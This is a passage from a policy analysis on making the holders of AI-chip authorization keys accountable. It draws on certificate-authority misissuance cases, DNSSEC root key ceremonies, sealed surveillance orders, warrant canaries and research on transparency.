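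At least one of the certificates named a fictional organisation, TEST D.D., and together they listed 15 other names, most of them unregistered. According to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*, Fina said it had been testing its own systems and somebody had entered the wrong address. Fina revoked five of the twelve certificates within 33 minutes, but the other seven remained valid for nine to 102 days. It had revoked nine of the twelve by the time outsiders raised the alarm.

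To impersonate Cloudflare's service, an attacker would have needed a certificate's private key, a victim whose software trusted Fina, and a way to intercept the victim's traffic. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, while Apple's, Google's and Mozilla's did not. Fina said it had kept the private keys under its control and destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare searched historical routing records and found no sign that anyone had diverted traffic meant for 1.1.1.1, though it acknowledged that it usually cannot detect an attacker positioned between a user and its servers.

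Cloudflare runs certificate logs and a monitor that warns customers about unexpected certificates for their sites, but it learned of these certificates from outsiders. On 1 September 2025, somebody posted about them on Hacker News, a discussion site. The next day a report reached Cloudflare through its channel for outside security researchers. Staff misjudged the importance of that report and of a second one early on 3 September. Later that morning the right team saw a message about the certificates on a public mailing list, about 30 hours after the first report to the company and more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued.

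Cloudflare notified Fina and Microsoft within 80 minutes, and Microsoft was blocking the certificates within ten and a half hours. Fina revoked the last three the next morning.

Cloudflare lists three failures in its own monitoring:

- Its system did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses.
- It had not built good enough filters, so staff could not keep up with the huge number of legitimate certificates for Cloudflare's names.
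- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all its domains.

It also calls the detection lucky. Browsers reject unlogged certificates, but most programs that contact 1.1.1.1 directly do not check whether a certificate was logged. Fina could have kept the certificates out of the logs, and they would have worked just as well against those programs. Detecting improper chip authorizations would depend on the same luck if the chips did not check the log.

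Since then, Chrome has tightened its rules for the certificate authorities it trusts. DigiCert announced that it would log every public certificate it issued from June 2026, including test certificates, and cited Chrome's policy as the reason. The policy does not apply to Fina, which is not on Chrome's list of trusted authorities.

Ordinary audits apparently missed the certificates as well. Unmitigated Risk (2025), a blog about the security of web certificates, cites audits in which reviewers are supposed to examine about 3 percent of an authority's certificates. If reviewers chose 3 percent of Fina's at random, the chance of including at least one of the twelve would be:

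1 − 0.97^12 ≈ 31 percent

The blog adds that authorities select the sample themselves, which could lower the chance further. A log lets anyone search all the certificates instead of a sample.

Even in a small log of weekly authorizations, monitors could repeat Cloudflare's mistake with IP addresses. For example, they might look only for unscheduled authorizations and miss a change of keys. They should therefore raise an alarm about any entry they cannot classify. Outsiders who found a false authorization would also need somewhere to report it, staffed by people who could recognize the problem.

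### Symantec and Entrust

On 14 September 2015, Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the logs and made it public four days later, according to *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015). Chrome did not yet require logging for most certificates, but since that January it had required logging for extended-validation certificates, which involve additional checks on the buyer. The google.com precertificate happened to be one of these.

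Symantec investigated and admitted to 23 unauthorized test certificates affecting five organisations. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, replied that Google had found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec then admitted to another 164, as Wilson (2015) told Mozilla's mailing list that October in *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident*. *Quantifying Untrusted Symantec Certificates* (2018) puts the eventual total at about 2,600.

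Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all its certificates. In January 2017 it emerged that Symantec had improperly issued at least 30,000 certificates over several years. That September Google announced a timetable for ending Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert the same year.

Symantec was penalized despite its size. *Thoughts on Google versus Symantec* ranks it among the three largest certificate providers and notes that Amazon, PayPal and even Google relied on its certificates. But two years passed between the discovery of the google.com precertificate and the announcement of the timetable. A log of chip authorizations might expose a violation within minutes, but a response that took two years would still come too late for a one-year pause.

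Google used this power again in June 2024, when it announced that later that year Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established certificate authority. Google cited repeated rule violations and unkept promises to improve. The case did not involve impersonation, which suggests that a signer can lose its trusted status through persistent carelessness.

The logs also made the penalty easier to impose. Chrome decided whether an Entrust certificate was new by checking the earliest log timestamp in it. Customers could keep using their old certificates until they expired, and Entrust could not evade the deadline by putting a false date on a new one. A log of chip authorizations could support a similar penalty: chips would accept a key holder's signatures only if those signatures had entered the log before a certain date. The chips would still need a trustworthy way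 to learn that date.

Entrust was well known but issued only a small share of the web's certificates, so its removal is weak evidence that a very large signer could be removed. In September 2025, Unmitigated Risk reported that the organisation behind Let's Encrypt had issued 46.5 percent of unexpired precertificates and DigiCert 22.2 percent. A browser that suddenly rejected either one's certificates would lock its users out of a large part of the web. An authority that signs for every AI chip in the world would be even more dominant.

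### Misuse that nobody reported

Incident reports describe only the misuse that somebody found, so they cannot show how often misuse goes undetected. In Symantec's case, the count rose from 23 to about 2,600 and then to at least 30,000 as people kept looking. A year without incident reports could mean that the signers were honest or that nobody was reading the logs closely.

Monitors could estimate part of what they miss by comparing their results. Suppose two monitors independently search the same log. One finds 20 false certificates, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first monitor found 10 of the second's 15, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all the false certificates, the total is about 30. Together the monitors found 25, so about 5 remain undiscovered. This estimate would be too low if both monitors tended to miss the same kind of certificate, such as those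 for numerical addresses. It would also leave out certificates that were never logged.

The benefits of a log are just as hard to count. Unmitigated Risk points out that nobody knows how many attackers gave up because a false certificate would have become public. An empty list of incidents could mean that the log deterred every attack or that it missed every attack.

### Who could remove a key holder?

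Browser makers could punish Symantec and Entrust because they control which certificate authorities' signatures their browsers accept. Geoff Huston, chief scientist of the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC, told iTnews that anyone can set up a certificate authority, and that the important question is who will trust its certificates. A browser maker can withdraw its trust through a software update without the authority's consent, and website owners can buy their next certificate from a competitor. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* similarly lets Chrome remove an operator's logs "at any time, and for any reason".

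Browser makers have even used this power against a government. In 2013, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk, they blocked certificates from a French state authority that impersonated Google. The blog says governments can push back, and it reads the European regulation eIDAS 2.0 as requiring browsers to trust certain authorities approved by member states, whatever their technical record. It strongly opposes the regulation and says browser makers were negotiating over how to apply it.

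The proposed holders of AI chip keys include major international bodies and great powers, and it is not obvious that anyone has comparable power over them.

The other key holders are the nearest candidates to impose penalties, but they cannot do so reliably under an ordinary quorum rule. Suppose k of n holders must sign. If a wrongful refusal succeeds, at most k − 1 holders are still willing to sign, too few to approve anything, including removing those who refused. A wrongful signature requires k colluding holders. The others can form a quorum only if k is at most half of n, and even then the colluders also have a quorum and can vote to remove the others.

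Expulsion would therefore need a separate rule. Suppose five states must all sign each authorization, but any four can expel the fifth. Four states could then expel one that was blocking a necessary repair. They could also expel one that refused in good faith to exempt a military data centre from a pause, and then sign the exemption themselves. In effect, four states could wrongfully sign an authorization instead of all five being needed. A notice period would slow such an expulsion and a log would make it public, but neither would prevent it.

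Courts could act against a key holder that was a company or a national regulator, at least in countries where courts are independent. They have much less power over states and over international bodies, which usually have immunity in national courts. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. If the losing state ignores the judgment, the winner can turn to the UN Security Council, but five great powers have a veto there, and some of them are among the countries most likely to hold a key. A log would not give a court power over a state that rejected its authority.

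Chip makers are more like browser makers, because they decide which public keys a chip accepts. They could leave a discredited holder's key out of the next generation of chips. Chips already in use would be harder to change, because their keys are either fixed in the wiring or replaceable only with the old signers' approval. A chip maker that could replace the keys remotely would hold the most powerful key in the scheme, and somebody would have to monitor it too. Chip makers also need export licences from governments and have to obey the laws of the countries where they operate, so one would be unlikely to defy its own government over a key.

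Chip owners might try to punish a key holder by buying from another supplier. Website owners can switch certificate authorities easily because a certificate from a different authority works on the same website. AI chips accept only the keys they were made with, so an owner would have to replace expensive hardware. The owner would also need a supplier of comparable chips that were controlled by different key holders or by none. If many such chips were on sale, owners could punish a key holder by switching, but key holders could no longer enforce a pause.

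### Exposure without an enforcer

Publicity can still affect the behaviour of a key holder that nobody can remove. After Cloudflare notified it, Fina revoked the remaining certificates within 18 hours and promised to prevent a repetition, even though Chrome, Apple and Mozilla did not trust it and so could not threaten to remove it. Symantec fired the employees who had issued the Google certificates. Neither example is conclusive, because Microsoft could have removed Fina from its list, and *Quantifying Untrusted Symantec Certificates* attributes the dismissals to public backlash and perhaps pressure from Google.

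Exposure should matter most when misuse depends on secrecy. If the authorization behind a secret exemption from a pause has to be public, rivals can copy it and restart their own chips, so the exemption brings no advantage even if nobody punishes the signers. The log would protect rivals from being cheated, but the pause would end and the public would lose the extra time it was meant to provide.

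A public log would do little to deter a key holder that openly refuses to sign in order to win a concession, because everyone would already know about the refusal. The log would add only a reliable record of the date and the request. Other governments could retaliate through trade or diplomacy, as they do in other disputes, but a great power might accept that retaliation in exchange for control over the world's AI chips.

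Public logs can also help attackers. Unmitigated Risk warns that they can search certificate logs for authorities with a history of careless issuance and target the weakest one. In a log of chip authorizations, late entries and mistaken signatures might likewise suggest which holder's key would be easiest to steal. Browser makers can remove a careless certificate authority before an attacker exploits it, but key holders who made such mistakes would keep their keys unless the scheme included a way to expel them.

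## Public records of other powerful keys and of secret orders

The key at the root of the internet's naming system is the closest existing counterpart to a key that authorizes AI chips. Computers all over the world rely on its signatures, which expire after three weeks, and its managers publish footage of themselves using it.

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so a resolver (a computer that looks up names for users) can detect false answers. These signatures form a chain that starts with the root key, which signs a short list of currently valid keys. Verisign, an American company, uses its own working keys to sign the root zone, the system's top-level directory. An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names, manages the root key and publishes the rules for managing it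 under the name IANA.

### A signing ceremony

The root key is kept in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that make signatures without revealing the key. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), activating one takes three of seven "crypto officers", who come from separate organisations and have no ties to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) gives each site its own seven officers and describes a signing roughly as follows:

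1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness escort two other staff members into the safe room. One knows the combination to the safe with the modules, and the other knows the combination to the safe with the officers' credentials.
2. Each officer's credentials are in a deposit box inside the second safe. The box opens only with both the officer's key and the administrator's.
3. Three officers present their credentials one at a time, which activates the module.
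4. The administrator loads Verisign's signing request. Software checks that it follows from the previous request, or a Verisign representative whom the participants know reads out its hash.
5. The module signs the lists of keys for the coming quarter. The administrator copies the signatures to portable media and deactivates the module.

IANA publishes the PIN for every smartcard, 11223344, in its policy, so security depends on who can physically reach the cards. Three corrupt officers could not sign anything by themselves, because they would need staff to let them into the building and open the safes. Five of the seven officers would have to stay away to block a signing.

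A separate group of seven people holds shares of the key that decrypts the backups. Five shares are enough to rebuild it, and each holder must prove every year that they still have theirs.

Outside witnesses attend, and IANA invited the public to watch a live broadcast of *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025). For the signing in Culpeper, Virginia, on 30 April 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) provides the script with the participants' annotations, footage from three cameras, the signing computer's operating system, logs from the computer and the security module, and certificates for the destruction of two old modules.

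Such a record would help a monitor of authorization keys because it shows people as well as signatures, so a holder who refused to sign would be seen refusing, on camera and in front of witnesses. But resolvers do not check whether a signature came from a published ceremony. If insiders secretly activated a module, resolvers would accept its signatures, just as chips that check only signatures would accept an unlogged authorization. The safes, the separation of roles and outside audits guard against this. IANA (2026) reported that the root key had passed its sixteenth consecutive audit without an exception.

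### Delays and signatures in reserve

A faulty safe delayed a ceremony planned for 18:00 UTC on Saturday 15 February 2020. Repairs would not be finished in time, according to a notice signed "kim" (2020) and posted to a public ICANN mailing list that day. The participants held the ceremony the next day. The delay did no harm because the new signatures were not needed until April.

This margin is part of the design. Under the 2022 procedure, a ceremony must take place at least 33 days before the quarter it covers. The participants sign nine key lists, one for each ten-day period, and each signature is valid for 21 days, so consecutive signatures overlap. A scheme with weekly authorizations signed at the last moment would have no such margin.

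The COVID-19 pandemic threatened to prevent several ceremonies in a row. According to ICANN, everyone but the staff on site had to attend remotely for a time. In April 2020, IANA changed its policy so that participants could sign further in advance if they had good reason to fear that later ceremonies could not be held. The operator must store the extra signatures securely and release them only as they come due. ICANN's affiliate and Verisign must both agree to the early signing, and executives at both must approve it.

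A reserve of signatures is a sensible precaution for the root key, since everyone wants the signatures to continue, but a reserve for AI chips would again create the danger that someone could use authorizations signed in advance to break a pause.

### The root key change of October 2026

On 11 October 2026, the root zone switched to a new key for only the second time since DNSSEC was introduced there. The date comes from IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* and from *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

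| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2025 | The new key appears in the root zone |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically start to trust it |
| 11 October 2026, 14:00 UTC | The new key starts signing |
| 11 January 2027 | Planned revocation of the old key |

According to JPRS, ICANN announced on 15 October that the switch had gone as planned. ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems had been affected.

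The automatic update resembles the notice period suggested earlier for changing chip signers. A resolver accepts a new root key only if the old key has signed it and the resolver has seen it for at least 30 days. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that an attacker would therefore have to control the infrastructure for more than a month before resolvers trusted a false key. During that month, anyone could notice the false key in the root zone.

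The first root key change was harder. Its managers postponed it from 2017 to 2018, according to Wessels and Arends in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. For the second change, resolvers had 21 months to adopt the new key, and ICANN found that more than 95 percent of the resolvers that report their keys had done so. The managers also prepared for failure. The titles of logs from the April 2026 ceremony refer to extending the key change and to backing out of it, which suggests that participants signed alternative key lists for both. Under the 2022 procedure, the managers can reverse a key change at any stage before they revoke the old key.

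Chips with replaceable keys could follow the same pattern of publishing the new key early, accepting both keys for a long period and keeping a way to return to the old one. But the few percent that miss the change matter more for chips. ICANN (2026) warned that resolvers without the new key might fail to look up names, but their operators can fix this by installing the key. If 5 percent of a million AI chips missed a key change, 50,000 would stop working.

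### A key that few people want to withhold

The root key's record is weaker evidence about disputed decisions. The key's signatures keep the naming system working for everyone, including the countries and companies most hostile to each other. A crypto officer who refused to sign would gain almost nothing, and could stop the ceremony only if four of the other six also refused. The officers are volunteers with no contractual duty to attend, and this arrangement has worked in part because they have so little personally at stake.

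ICANN has faced political pressure over the root zone itself. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine asked it to revoke Russia's country domains, including .ru. ICANN declined, saying it had to remain neutral. It could take that position because its job is to keep the system running. The holders of authorization keys for AI chips would have to decide when chips should stop, so any decision would favour somebody. A filmed ceremony could show which of them refused, but nobody has tested whether such a ceremony would still work if governments ordered their own citizens to stay away.

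### Accountability for sealed court orders

The root key's managers can publish nearly everything because their work contains few secrets. Courts that authorize surveillance have less freedom to publish, since disclosing an order that lets the police read a suspect's email would warn the suspect. Judges therefore seal such orders, and many stay sealed long after the investigation has ended. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge in Houston, found that judges in his court had sealed 3,886 electronic surveillance orders "until further order" between 1995 and 2007. Of those, 3,877 were still sealed in 2008.

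Smith proposed a public cover sheet with a few facts about each order. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a cryptographic alternative. A judge who issues an order posts a commitment to it on a public append-only ledger. Like the hidden log entries described earlier, the commitment fixes the order's contents without revealing them. Investigators then post a commitment to the request they send a technology company, and the company posts one to its response. Each also posts a zero-knowledge proof that its action is consistent with the earlier steps, for example that the company handed over no more than the judge allowed. When a court unseals the order, anyone can check it against the judge's commitment.

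The second part of the design produces public totals without showing anyone the individual numbers. Suppose judge A has issued four orders and judge B seven. Each splits their number into three random-looking parts that add up to it, and sends one part to each of three courts:

| | Court X | Court Y | Court Z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 31 | −12 | −15 | 4 |
| Judge B | −20 | 45 | −18 | 7 |
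| Court's subtotal | 11 | 33 | −33 | 11 |

The courts publish only their subtotals, which add up to 11. No court can work out either judge's number from the parts it received. Real systems do this arithmetic with numbers that wrap around at a fixed size, so the parts reveal nothing. More complex versions can compute other results, such as whether a count exceeds a threshold.

Frankle and colleagues arranged the calculation to match the structure of the US federal courts, with lower-court judges sending their parts to the regional appeals courts. They built a prototype and reported that both the joint calculation and the proofs run efficiently at the scale of the federal judiciary. Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle to adoption, since a court system would publish totals perhaps a few times a year. No court is publicly known to use the system.

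The same method would suit several national authorities that license AI chips and do not want to show each other their files. They could publish the combined number of refusals for each country while keeping the refused owners' names secret. However, an authority could enter a false number unless it had to prove that the number matched its logged commitments. Small totals can also reveal who was refused, for example when only one company in a country owns covered chips.

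The system also has no record of an order that nobody posts. A company could close this gap by refusing to obey any order without a matching commitment, much as a chip could reject an unlogged authorization. Refusing would risk contempt of court, so judges or legislators would first have to make the rule binding.

### Warrant canaries

Some companies have tried to reveal secret orders with a warrant canary, a regular statement that the company has received no secret order of a certain kind. If an order arrives with a ban on disclosing it, the company stops making the statement, and readers are supposed to infer that it received one. The scheme assumes that a government can forbid people to speak more easily than it can force them to lie. American courts have not settled whether that is true of canaries.

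Apple's first transparency report, in November 2013, included a statement that the company had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which was then used to collect telephone records in bulk. Apple left the statement out of later reports. Journalists noticed in September 2014, and some concluded that Apple had received such an order. But in January 2014 the Justice Department had issued new rules that let companies report national security orders only in broad bands, such as 0 to 249. Apple might instead have dropped the statement because it could no longer report an exact zero for one type of order.

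Riseup, a collective that provides email to activists, failed to renew its quarterly canary in November 2016, and users feared that the government had gained broad access to their messages. In February 2017, Riseup disclosed that it had complied with two sealed FBI warrants, one concerning the contact address of an extortion ring and the other an account used for ransomware. It said that its canary had been so broad that renewing it would have violated the gag order. Users therefore received the same alarm for two narrow criminal investigations as they would have for a threat to everyone. Riseup later replaced the canary with a narrower one.

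Canary Watch, a project that included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, tracked nearly 70 warrant canaries before it stopped in 2016. Its organisers found that it was often hard to tell whether a change meant anything, because companies used different formats and sometimes changed or delayed their statements for reasons unrelated to secret orders.

Key holders for AI chips could avoid some of this confusion with fixed wording, a firm deadline and a separate statement for each decision, as in the weekly slots proposed earlier. They could also be allowed to refuse openly, which a company under a gag order cannot do. Even so, Riseup's users waited about three months for an explanation, and got one only because Riseup could eventually speak.

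### Does publication change what officials do?

No study appears to isolate how publishing surveillance records affects the officials who conduct the surveillance. The published number that has changed most is the count of FBI searches for Americans' communications in data collected under Section 702, a law that lets US agencies monitor foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes this count in its annual transparency reports.

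| Twelve months ending in November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | about 3 million |
| 2022 | about 119,000 |
| 2023 | about 57,000 |
| 2024 | about 5,500 |

The number of searches fell after the 2021 number became public in April 2022, but without a comparison group it is impossible to say how much of the decline was due to publication. The FBI had already changed its systems in mid-2021 so that employees had to opt in before searching this data, and it later added training and approval requirements. During the same period, the court that supervises the programme criticized the FBI's searches, and Congress was debating whether to renew the law. One group of about 1.9 million searches, related to attempted attacks on critical infrastructure, also inflated the 2021 number.

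Publishing totals can also leave serious problems undetected. For decades, the US government has published the yearly number of applications to its foreign intelligence surveillance court. In 2020, the Justice Department's inspector general examined 29 FBI applications to monitor Americans. The FBI could not produce the supporting file for four of them, and the inspector general found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all of the other 25. Outsiders could not have found these problems from the totals, and the inspector general needed access to the files to find them.

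The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 is another discouraging example. It requires presidents to publish their declarations of emergency, and requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each one. Neither chamber held a vote to end an emergency under the act until 2019, when both voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border and he vetoed the resolution. More than 40 years after Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, presidents were still renewing it. Publication clearly did not make Congress carry out its reviews, although nobody can know how many emergencies presidents would have declared if they could have kept them secret.

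There are better-designed studies of other kinds of official power. Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by lottery, audited how they spent federal money and published the results. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent and raised the likelihood of legal action by 20 percent. Because the selection was random, the audits probably caused the difference. The paper attributes most of the improvement to officials' fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. The effect is modest and comes from a programme in which inspectors collected evidence that courts could use, so it offers little reassurance about key holders whom no court can reach.

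For committees that control a key, the Federal Reserve is a closer comparison. Most members of its interest-rate committee did not know that transcripts of their meetings survived until 1993, when they learned that the Fed would publish them after about five years. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared how newer and more experienced members spoke before and after the change. They expected newer members to react more strongly because they had reputations to build. The newer members prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more, and the better preparation seems to have affected the debate more than the conformity did. That supports publishing a key committee's minutes after a delay, though the study measured what members said and could not show whether their decisions improved.

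A randomized experiment in Vietnam suggests that publicity may discourage officials from speaking out where they answer to a ruling party. Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, had a popular news site publish detailed information about the performance of randomly selected members of the national assembly. On average, the publicity did not change how these members questioned ministers. In provinces where more people used the internet, however, the selected members spoke less and were less likely to return to the assembly. A representative of an authoritarian state who held an authorization key might likewise avoid objecting publicly to an improper authorization, because superiors would also be reading the log.
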